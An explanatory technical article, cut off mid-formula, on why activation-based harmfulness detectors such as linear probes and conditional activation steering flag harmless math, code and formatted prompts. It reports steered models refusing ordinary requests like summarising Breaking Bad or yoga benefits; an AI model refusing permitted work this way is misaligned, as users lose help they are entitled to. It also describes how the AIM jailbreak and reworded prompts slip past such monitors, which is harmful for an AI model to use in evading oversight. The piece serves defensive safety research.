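# Why activation-based harmfulness detectors misfire on math, code and structured text

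## How a detector reads harmfulness from a model's activations

An activation-based harmfulness detector estimates whether a request to a language model is harmful from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request, instead of from the request's wording. Companies that serve large models have begun to use such detectors against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the detectors Google deployed on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with designs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

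These detectors sometimes raise false alarms. Some detectors have flagged harmless math problems, source code or formatted data with no evident link to weapons or hacking, while others correctly pass the same material. Knowing what the detectors measure helps explain how this can happen.

### From prompt to flag

A user might make a harmless request, such as asking how many loaves a baker sells in 7 hours if she sells 12 an hour. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Each token begins as a fixed list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the list it received.

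An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. If the baker problem is 25 tokens long, the model produces 800 activations for it across its 32 layers, and the developer has to choose which to use.

A detector usually reads activations at the last token of the prompt. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the tokens at the end can carry information about the whole request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used activations from the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.) appended a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information and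 used the activations at the question's final token. A detector can also score every token and combine the scores.

There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every pairing of layer and formatting token and kept the one that worked best on a small validation set. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concatenated the activations of all layers and found that probes using fewer layers let more attacks through. Developers who search for the best layer use the harmful and harmless prompts they have, so the choice of layer is also fitted to those prompts.

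A formula then turns the chosen activation into a single number, the score, and the detector flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold, τ. Suppose τ is 0.5. If the baker problem scores 0.03, the detector doesn't flag it. If it scores 0.6, the detector wrongly flags an arithmetic problem as harmful.

### Three families of score

The most common detector is the linear probe, a small classifier with one weight for each number in the activation:

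p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until prompts labelled harmful score high and those labelled harmless score low. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a detector this way on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. Some developers put a small neural network before the sigmoid. Alfano and colleagues' detector, for example, has roughly 350,000 trainable parameters and carries information from one token to the next.

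A second family measures how closely an activation lines up with a reference direction. The developer averages the activations of harmful prompts, averages those of harmless prompts, and subtracts:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

score = cos(h, r) = (h·r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction), and it does not depend on the activation's length. Conditional activation steering, the method that produced the clearest published misfire on math, also uses the cosine to compare inputs with a direction, but it finds that direction, called the condition vector, differently.

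Arditi and colleagues built their direction r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added it to a model's activations during harmless requests, the model refused them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts can also produce refusal. A detector built on it may be measuring how close the model is to refusing, which isn't quite the same as harmfulness.

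A threshold of zero on a similarity score can do badly at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. *AnchorKV* (2026), which applies a difference-of-means direction to the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens, found that both kinds of prompt scored below zero. The two groups were still distinguishable, but the developers had to find the dividing line from data.

The third family asks how far an activation lies from known examples. Mahalanobis distance measures the distance to the centre μ of a group while allowing for the group's shape, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

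d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose harmless chat prompts have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. If squared distance is divided by variance, an input three units from the centre scores 0.09 if it lies along the first axis and 9 if it lies along the second. The same displacement counts a hundred times as much along the axis where the known examples vary less. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) fits one centre to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, and scores each activation by its squared distance from the harmless centre minus its squared distance from the malicious centre.

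A nearest-neighbour score needs no centre. It averages the distance from the input to its K closest reference examples:

d(h) = (1/K) Σⱼ ‖h − hⱼ‖

The result depends heavily on which examples go into the reference set. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), which applies this formula to a model's output probabilities instead of its activations, uses only harmful queries as references, because they form a tight cluster while harmless queries vary widely. *Trust The Typical* (2026) instead models only safe text, using embeddings (numerical representations of the text), and treats off-topic queries as well as harmful ones as outside the safe group. The first kind of detector would therefore pass a math problem unlike anything in either reference set, while the second would flag it.

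### Counting the errors

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

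In an invented test, four harmful prompts score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45. Of the ten harmless prompts, eight are ordinary chat and score below 0.3, and two are math problems that score 0.70 and 0.60. With the threshold τ at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and flags two of the ten harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Pairing each harmful prompt with each harmless one gives 40 pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 38 of them, for an AUROC of 0.95.

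The detector flags every math problem in the test, even though its overall results look good. The 20% false positive rate combines 0% on chat with 100% on math. Raising τ to 0.75 lets both math problems pass, and the detector still catches the same three harmful prompts. The AUROC stays at 0.95 because the scores don't change.

Real detectors can also rank prompts well but classify them poorly, sometimes missing attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK, a detector that ranks harmful and harmless reference prompts by their closeness to the input. On Llama-2, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of attacks, but it caught 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

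A false-positive rate also means little without the name of the harmless set behind it. Five sets matter most here:

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, much like the one about the baker.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems, dense with formulas.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) holds about a thousand short programming tasks, each with a solution and tests.
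- Alpaca is a set of 52,000 general instructions that an OpenAI model generated, and a common source of harmless training prompts.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Liu and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 1.5% on XSTest and Alpaca. This is good evidence about sensitive-sounding questions and everyday instructions, but hardly any about competition math or long source files, which neither dataset was built to cover.

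### What a flag sets off, and why developers accept the risk

How much harm a false positive does depends on what the system does next. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, in which a probe can let a request continue, mark it, or abort it. If a probe only writes to a log, its false positives don't affect the user. Liu and colleagues' system pauses the reply and has a language model check the text. If the check finds nothing harmful, the system resets the score and resumes generation.

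Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a probe to decide which exchanges go to a larger classifier. They ran this system alongside real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal, so roughly 99 in every 100 escalated exchanges were not marked for refusal. The probe can therefore be wrong quite often without users noticing. Errors are much more visible with conditional steering, which adds a refusal vector to the activations when its score crosses the threshold. A false positive on an algebra problem then makes the model refuse to help.

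Developers put up with some of this mainly because a detector adds only a little arithmetic to activations the model has to compute anyway. By contrast, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the cost of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25% of the cost of running Sonnet itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A probe can also flag a request before the model starts to answer.

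The more ambitious argument, that activations hold evidence missing from the text, has less support. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained some monitors on activations from the run being judged, and others on activations from a reworded or reformatted copy of the same exchange. Monitors trained on the original activations did better than those trained on the best altered copy, but by at most 0.014 AUROC. The tests covered models that followed a user's hint or an instruction planted in a document, so the figure may not apply to harmful requests. For now, saving computation is the stronger reason to use activations.

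### Candidate explanations for a misfire

There are three possible explanations for why any of these kinds of detector would flag the baker problem. They are easy to confuse because they describe different parts of the same process.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers fitted the detector on and the inputs it later receives. For example, a probe fitted on chat requests is under shift when it is applied to LaTeX or JSON. Shift alone does not predict a false alarm, since an unfamiliar input could just as well score too low. One linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained without long prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

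A surface feature is a property of wording or format that goes with the harmful label in the training data but isn't itself harmful. Many requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, open with a command such as "Write" or "Develop", and MBPP's tasks typically open with "Write a function". A probe could in principle learn to treat such commands as a sign of harm and give Python exercises higher scores as a result. This is a conjecture about code, but formatting can change a score. Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted entries in MTK's pool of harmful references. The more of these entries a random draw of references contained, the better MTK ranked one family of attacks above harmless prompts (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). They showed this only on Llama-2, and only for attacks, not for harmless text.

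A detector's geometry affects how it scores activations unlike those the developers used to build it. A linear probe assigns every activation a score and cannot mark one as unfamiliar, so the score can approach 1 in regions with no training examples. Distance scores can instead flag harmless inputs because they are unusual. Tehabsim and colleagues concluded that MTK responds to departures from the pattern of harmless prompts and does not track how malicious a prompt is.

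More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Competition math might be absent from the training prompts, share phrasing with the harmful ones, and have activations in a region where the score happens to be high. Different experiments can test each explanation. Adding math to the harmless training set tests whether the missing data mattered, rewriting the same problem in plain prose tests whether the format affects the score, and plotting the activations shows where math lies relative to the boundary.

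Any explanation must also account for detectors that do not misfire on math. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a detector, HERALD, that classified every GSM8K math prompt as harmless in tests on four models and made more of its mistakes on the everyday instructions in Alpaca.

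## How a similarity threshold came to refuse math problems

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which was meant to stop refusal vectors from blocking harmless requests along with harmful ones. CAST checks the prompt first and adds the refusal vector only if the prompt seems harmful. When other researchers later tried CAST on three models, each model got all 200 of its math questions wrong.

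### Building the rule

CAST uses two vectors, both built from pairs of contrasting examples. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 Alpaca instructions and followed each with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 openings of a compliant answer. For the condition vector, which is used to decide whether to refuse, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They then paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction as the harmless example.

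At each layer, Lee and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and subtracted the overall mean μ. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these averages varied most, which became the condition vector c. PCA doesn't use the labels, so c reflects whatever differs most among the prompts, which may include more than harm. They warn, for example, that averaging over all tokens could introduce biases related to length.

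When a new prompt arrives, CAST takes its activation h at one chosen layer and projects it onto c. The projection is the part of h that lies along c, and the score is the cosine between h and this projection:

score = cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

If the score falls on the harmful side of a threshold θ, CAST adds the refusal vector as the model generates each token of its reply. CAST decides once, from the prompt, so a false positive affects the whole answer.

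The harmful side can be above or below θ, depending on the layer. A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the rule flags). The search selected quite different rules for the seven models. The last two columns give refusal rates without and with CAST.

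| Model | Layer | Fires when the score is | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 8 | above 0.031 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 7 | above 0.139 | 80.7% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 3.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 15 | above 0.05 | 46.2% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 1.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 2 | above 0.558 | 35.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 6.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 8 | below 0.04 | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
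| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 7 | below 0.048 | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 8 | below 0.065 | 25.8% → 83.3% | 2.4% → 3.0% |

The harmless test prompts were 500 unseen instructions from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied the harmless training prompts. CAST raised the refusal rate on them by at most 6.6 percentage points, and the three rules that fire when similarity is below their threshold did no worse than the others. Lee and colleagues ran no math or code benchmark, so developers could not have learned of problems with either from their results.

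Lee and colleagues' software also has a confusing setting. The option "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the score, so the rule fires when the score is above θ. A developer who thinks it means that the score is smaller will reverse the rule. They show that a reversed rule steers exactly the prompts that the original leaves alone.

### What the score measures

The cosine between a vector and its own projection simplifies. The dot product of h with proj_c h is (c·h)² / ‖c‖², and the length of the projection is |c·h| / ‖c‖. Dividing the first by the second and by ‖h‖ gives:

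score = |c·h| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) = |cos(h, c)|

The score is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and the condition vector c. It ranges from 0, when the activation is at right angles to c, to 1, when the activation points either directly along c or directly away from it.

This helps explain why some rules fire above the threshold and others below. Lee and colleagues subtract the mean μ when they compute c, but the formula for the score uses the raw activation. The dot product with c then has two parts:

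h·c = μ·c + (h − μ)·c

Suppose c points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones, so that the second part is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. If μ·c is large and positive, harmful prompts are further from zero than harmless ones and score higher. If it is large and negative, they are closer to zero and score lower, so the grid search has to choose a rule that fires below θ. The direction of the comparison can therefore depend on an offset that both groups share and that is unrelated to harm.

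Whether the rule fires above or below θ matters a great deal for unfamiliar input. A rule that fires above θ refuses only prompts whose activations align with c, whereas under one that fires below θ, alignment with c marks a prompt as harmless and everything else is refused, including any prompt whose activation is nearly orthogonal to c.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly orthogonal to any given one, so a vector that has nothing in common with c is normally nearly orthogonal to it. Hermes 2 Pro's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between c and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The Hermes threshold of 0.048 is about three standard deviations from zero, so the rule would fire on roughly 99.8% of random directions. Real activations are far from random, so this figure doesn't predict how often the rule would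 fire on math.

Lee and colleagues used a similar property when they reversed CAST rules to make a model answer only one kind of request, such as health questions, and refuse all others. The reversed rules also blocked requests about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which had appeared in training, because they blocked anything that didn't match the chosen category. This is helpful when a developer wants a chatbot to stay on one subject. A harmfulness rule that fires below its threshold may work in much the same way, with Alpaca-style instructions as the permitted subject.

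The simplification to |cos(h, c)| is exact for the paper's formula, but the software also applies tanh to each number in the projection. This squeezes large values into the range from −1 to 1 and leaves small ones almost unchanged. The score is therefore only approximately the absolute cosine, and it can vary with the length of h. The approximation is best when the projection is small, as it usually is for an activation nearly orthogonal to c. Reversing the sign of h still doesn't change the score.

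### An invented example

In this invented example, each activation has three numbers instead of 4,096, the condition vector is c = (1, 0, 0), and the rule fires when the score is below 0.4.

- A harmless chat prompt has the activation (−3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so its score is 3/5 = 0.60 and it passes.
- A harmful prompt has the activation (−7, 24, 0). Its length is 25, so its score is 7/25 = 0.28 and the model refuses.
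- A math problem has the activation (1, 0, 10). Its length is about 10.05, so its score is about 0.10 and the model refuses.

The math problem gets the lowest score of the three, although its activation is nearly at right angles to the harmful prompt's. Most of its activation lies along the third axis, where the other two prompts' activations have no component. The rule refuses the math problem because its activation is so dissimilar to c.

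At another layer, the harmful prompt might score 0.60 and the chat prompt 0.28, with the math problem still at 0.10. A rule that fires *above* 0.4 would then separate the harmful prompt from the chat prompt just as well and let the math problem through. Both rules get a perfect F1 score on the chat and harmful prompts. The grid search has no math among its examples, so it has no basis for preferring the second rule, even though only that rule lets the model answer math problems.

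### Zero out of 200

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared CAST with their own steering method on three open models. They used 100 random questions each from MATH-500 and GSM8K, the safe prompts in XSTest, and AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general instructions with reference answers. Each unmodified model has a win rate of exactly 50% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that its own answers served as the reference. In the table, "always-on vector" means a refusal vector that they added to the activations for every prompt.

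| Model | Defence | MATH-500 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 45% | 81% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| | CAST | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 31.1% |
| | always-on vector | 37% | 65% | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| | Circuit Breaker | 18% | 48% | 84.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 67% | 96% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| | CAST | 0% | 0% | 93.6% | 26.9% |
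| | always-on vector | 2% | 1% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| | Circuit Breaker | 22% | 17% | 72.8% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 44% | 79% | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| | CAST | 0% | 0% | 76.4% | 24.7% |
| | always-on vector | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| | Circuit Breaker | 39% | 73% | 81.6% | 40.4% |

With CAST, all three models scored zero on both math sets. Sheng and colleagues concluded that CAST misclassifies math problems as malicious prompts and triggers refusal. To check, they plotted the distributions of CAST's scores on Llama for ordinary harmless prompts, harmful prompts and the two math sets. Most of the math prompts fell in the region where CAST adds the refusal vector. In this setup, that region lay below the threshold, as it must for the orthogonality explanation to hold.

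### Did the detector cause the zeros?

The accuracy of a model with CAST depends on how often CAST fires and on how much damage the refusal vector does when it fires:

accuracy = (1 − f) × a₀ + f × a₁

Here f is the share of questions on which CAST steers the model, a₁ is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of zero requires f to be close to 1 and a₁ to be close to 0, and the detector determines only f.

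There is good evidence that f was close to 1 on Llama. If five of the 100 GSM8K questions had not been steered, and Llama had answered each with its usual 81% accuracy, the chance of getting all five wrong would be about 1 in 4,000. So either CAST steered nearly every question or something else went wrong, such as a fault in the evaluation script. The plotted scores make a fault less likely. Sheng and colleagues published no such plot for Qwen or Gemma, so for those models the misfire is inferred from their zero accuracy.

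The always-on vector shows that steering strength matters too. It steered every math question (f = 1 by design), yet Llama still solved 65% of GSM8K and 37% of MATH-500. The same vector made Llama refuse nearly all of XSTest's alarming-sounding prompts, cutting its compliance to 4%. If CAST had misfired just as often with a refusal vector as mild as this one, Llama would have lost 16 points on GSM8K instead of 81. But on Qwen and Gemma, the always-on vector alone removed nearly all math ability.

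Sheng and colleagues give no sample answers to math questions, so it's also unclear whether the models with CAST refused the problems or produced nonsense. Their samples for harmless chat show both. Llama with CAST declined to summarise the television series *Breaking Bad*, while Gemma with CAST, asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, rambled about whether it could give medical advice and recommended greasy food.

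CAST cut win rates on AlpacaEval by 19 to 25 points, so it must have steered many ordinary instructions. If the answers it left alone won half their comparisons and the answers it steered always lost, CAST steered roughly 38% of the prompts on Llama, 46% on Qwen and 51% on Gemma. The shares would be higher if steered answers sometimes won. Lee and colleagues measured harmless refusal rates of only 1.8% to 6.8%. The test sets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the rules in the later test were much looser than the original ones.

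Sheng and colleagues don't state the layer, threshold or steering strength they used for CAST. They had no published rule for general harmfulness on Llama to copy, because the rules Lee and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 cover only specific topics, such as legal or health questions. They may have ended up with a poor rule, and they had less reason to tune CAST carefully because it competed with the method they were proposing. It seems unlikely that they just reversed the comparison, because CAST raised the average share of jailbreak attacks that Llama resisted from 48% to 81% and hardly changed its answers to XSTest. A reversed rule should have done roughly the opposite.

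### Alarming words and a missed attack

The XSTest results suggest that CAST does not refuse math problems mainly because of alarming words, although such problems do contain phrases like "eliminate" and "divide and conquer". Compliance with XSTest's safe but alarming prompts fell by only 2.4 points on Llama, 3.6 on Qwen and 5.6 on Gemma. A detector that responded mainly to such words would have refused these prompts much more often than GSM8K questions, which are typically about shopping or baking.

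This evidence is weaker for Qwen than for the other two models. A language model judged compliance, counting any direct attempt to answer as compliance, whether right or wrong. With the always-on vector, Qwen complied with 71.6% of XSTest prompts although all were steered, so high compliance on Qwen doesn't show that the detector did not fire. The always-on vector reduced compliance to 4% on Llama and 6% on Gemma. High compliance on those models is better evidence that CAST did not fire, though CAST's own refusal vector may have behaved differently from the always-on vector.

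CAST also missed some real attacks. One jailbreak in the test, AIM, tells the model to play a character who disregards ethics. Qwen resisted 25% of AIM attacks both with and without CAST, while the always-on vector stopped all of them. The likely reason is that CAST never fired on AIM. If so, AIM prompts scored on the harmless side of Qwen's threshold while grade-school math problems scored on the harmful side, and any threshold that caught AIM would also catch the math problems. To fix this ranking, CAST would need a different layer or condition vector.

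### Why Circuit Breaker's losses are a different matter

Circuit Breaker, a 2024 method from Andy Zou and colleagues, also lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K, from 96% to 17% for Qwen and from 81% to 48% for Llama. These drops don't show that a harmfulness detector misfired on math.

Circuit Breaker retrains the model before any user sends a prompt, using small added weight matrices, so that the internal states behind harmful answers break down and those answers fail. The altered weights then process every prompt in the same way. No detector scores prompts, compares them with a threshold or flags them, so there is no false-positive rate to measure.

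A retrained model can get a math problem wrong for several reasons. The training may have taught it to treat math like harmful content, which would resemble a detector error. It may also have damaged the weights used for arithmetic, or made long answers less coherent. You can't tell these apart from accuracy alone. A researcher could start by counting how many wrong answers are refusals, gibberish or ordinary mistakes, then check whether the activations on math problems have moved towards those on harmful prompts. The loss in accuracy also varied widely between models. Gemma lost only 6 points on GSM8K, which suggests that the details of each training run matter more than anything about math itself.

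CAST's detector produces a score before CAST changes anything, so researchers can examine the detector separately. The plot for Llama is therefore more informative than any of the accuracy figures.

### Later runs of CAST

Two later studies found much smaller losses with CAST. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models using MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics and computer science. It also tested the same refusal vector at the same strength without CAST's check, so that every question was steered. If CAST steered a random share of the questions, its loss should be that share of the loss from steering all of them, so comparing the two losses gives an estimate of how often CAST fired.

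| Model | Change in MMLU, always on | Change in MMLU, CAST | Estimated share steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −20.8 points | −3.4 points | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −21.6 points | −1.2 points | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 points | −0.1 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −17.2 points | −0.5 points | 3% |

These estimates are rough, but they are far below the near-total misfire rate on GSM8K. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The type of question could explain it, since an MMLU question with four short options looks little like a GSM8K word problem. MMLU is also less sensitive to steering on Llama, where even the always-on vector lowered the score by only 6 points.

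The two teams may also have chosen their thresholds differently. Lee and colleagues' search compared harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions. Canesse and colleagues built their condition vector from a similar contrast, but selected the layer, threshold and direction on a separate validation set. Its harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones: some reused their key words, and others kept their structure, including any multiple-choice format, but replaced the harmful content. Rules that fire on harmless multiple-choice questions, the format of MMLU, would therefore have scored worse in the search. This might explain the small losses, though nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the validation set. Canesse and colleagues report the ranges they searched but not the rules they selected, so it isn't known whether their rule for Llama fires above or below its threshold.

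Even with this more demanding search, CAST often refused harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. On new harmless prompts of the same two kinds, Llama's answer rate fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, and Gemma's fell from 98.8% to 76.8%. Llama's errors came more from prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and Gemma's more from prompts that shared its words. A developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed these errors, because both models lost less than one point there.

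In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used CAST to reduce toxic language instead of refusing harmful requests. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8% to 59.1% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and barely changed on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, they chose each method's settings to keep the loss on MMLU within 3%, so these results could not have included a large drop. The results show that CAST can reduce toxicity with little loss on MMLU, but not how often an ordinary search would find settings that do so.

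Neither study reports CAST's accuracy on GSM8K or MATH-500. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, but only on their own method and the steering methods it modifies. A direct replication would run CAST on Llama 3.1 8B with the math questions that Sheng and colleagues used, once with a rule that triggers refusal when similarity is below the threshold and once with a rule that triggers it when similarity is above. If the orthogonality explanation is right, the math problems should have cosines close to zero with the condition vector, and the second rule should not trigger refusal for most of them.

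## What detectors learn from their training prompts

Lee and colleagues built CAST's condition vector by comparing harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions. Most probes are trained on a similar contrast, with harmful examples from one collection and harmless examples from another. The collections differ in phrasing, length, topic and layout as well as in harm. A probe can use any of these differences to reduce its training error, and the labels don't show which one the developer meant.

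### How form comes to count as harm

In this invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The second is 3 if the request is a question and 0 if it is a command. Every harmful training prompt happens to be a question, with the activation (1, 3), and every harmless one a command, with the activation (0, 0). The difference of means is then:

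r = (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3)

With the dot product h·r as the score and a threshold of 5, halfway between the two groups, the detector gives these results:

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 3) | 10 | flags it, correctly |
| Harmless command | (0, 0) | 0 | passes it, correctly |
| Harmless question | (0, 3) | 9 | flags it, wrongly |
| Harmful command | (1, 0) | 1 | passes it, wrongly |

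The detector classifies all of its training data correctly but misclassifies both combinations missing from that data. Question form accounts for 9 of the 10 points because it moves the activation three times as far as harm does, and the dot product squares that distance. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would find the same direction.

If source code appeared mostly in the harmful training prompts, the detector could learn to associate code with harm. It would then flag harmless Python and pass harmful requests in prose. Adding harmless code to the training set would help, because the detector would then make errors on it that training could correct.

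### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in real probes. They took last-layer activations at the last token from seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and data.

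They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. They say accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points, although their results include some smaller falls. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points. On AdvBench and a similar set called HarmBench, it fell by 56 to 99 points. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful.

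Most of these errors are therefore missed attacks. The false-positive rate on Dolly was about 5% to 21%, which is high for everyday requests but far below the rate on math for CAST, which misfired on nearly every prompt. The pattern still resembles the invented example. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, contains questions, while AdvBench contains mostly commands, so a probe that had partly learned to tell questions from commands would miss AdvBench prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

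The probes were compared with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, usually above 95%, so such counts are enough to tell most of the datasets apart. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same information, because two methods can agree on easy data for different reasons.

### Replacing the harm and keeping the sentence

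To test what probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that responds to harm should not flag these rewritten prompts, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

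GPT-4o then reworded and restructured the cleaned prompts without adding harmful content. The table shows how often probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set flagged each version. All the prompts in the table are harmless.

| Model | Source of prompts | Flagged after cleaning | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
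| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues identified two cues the probes learned. One was instruction patterns, meaning the phrasing and structure typical of prompts in the harmful datasets. The other was trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

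In the cleaning step, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore read like misspelled harmful ones, and paraphrasing would have removed these oddities along with the sentence structure. The experiment shows that wording has a large effect on the probes, but it doesn't isolate grammar as the cause.

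Changing the probe made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also reached only about 23% to 30% accuracy on the cleaned prompts, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unseen attacks. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether the original prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. They didn't ask about the cleaned prompts, so it isn't known how well the models would have judged those.

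These tests make it more plausible that training on AdvBench's commands could lead a probe to flag Python exercises as harmful, but none of them used math or source code.

### Separation without understanding

If probes can separate harmful from harmless datasets by wording alone, they should work even in a model that hasn't learned what words mean. Maruyama and Pace tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. For each of 39 snapshots, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful prompts and on Alpaca instructions, then used it to score new prompts from the same two sources.

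The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher in the earliest snapshots, including one from near initialization, when the model's weights are close to random. At that point the weights can't encode what a weapon is, but the model still gives different words different vectors, which may be enough to produce a high AUROC.

As a simplification, suppose each activation is the average of its prompt's token vectors. If word w makes up a share p_w of the harmful training text and q_w of the harmless text, the difference of means is:

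r = Σ_w (p_w − q_w) e_w

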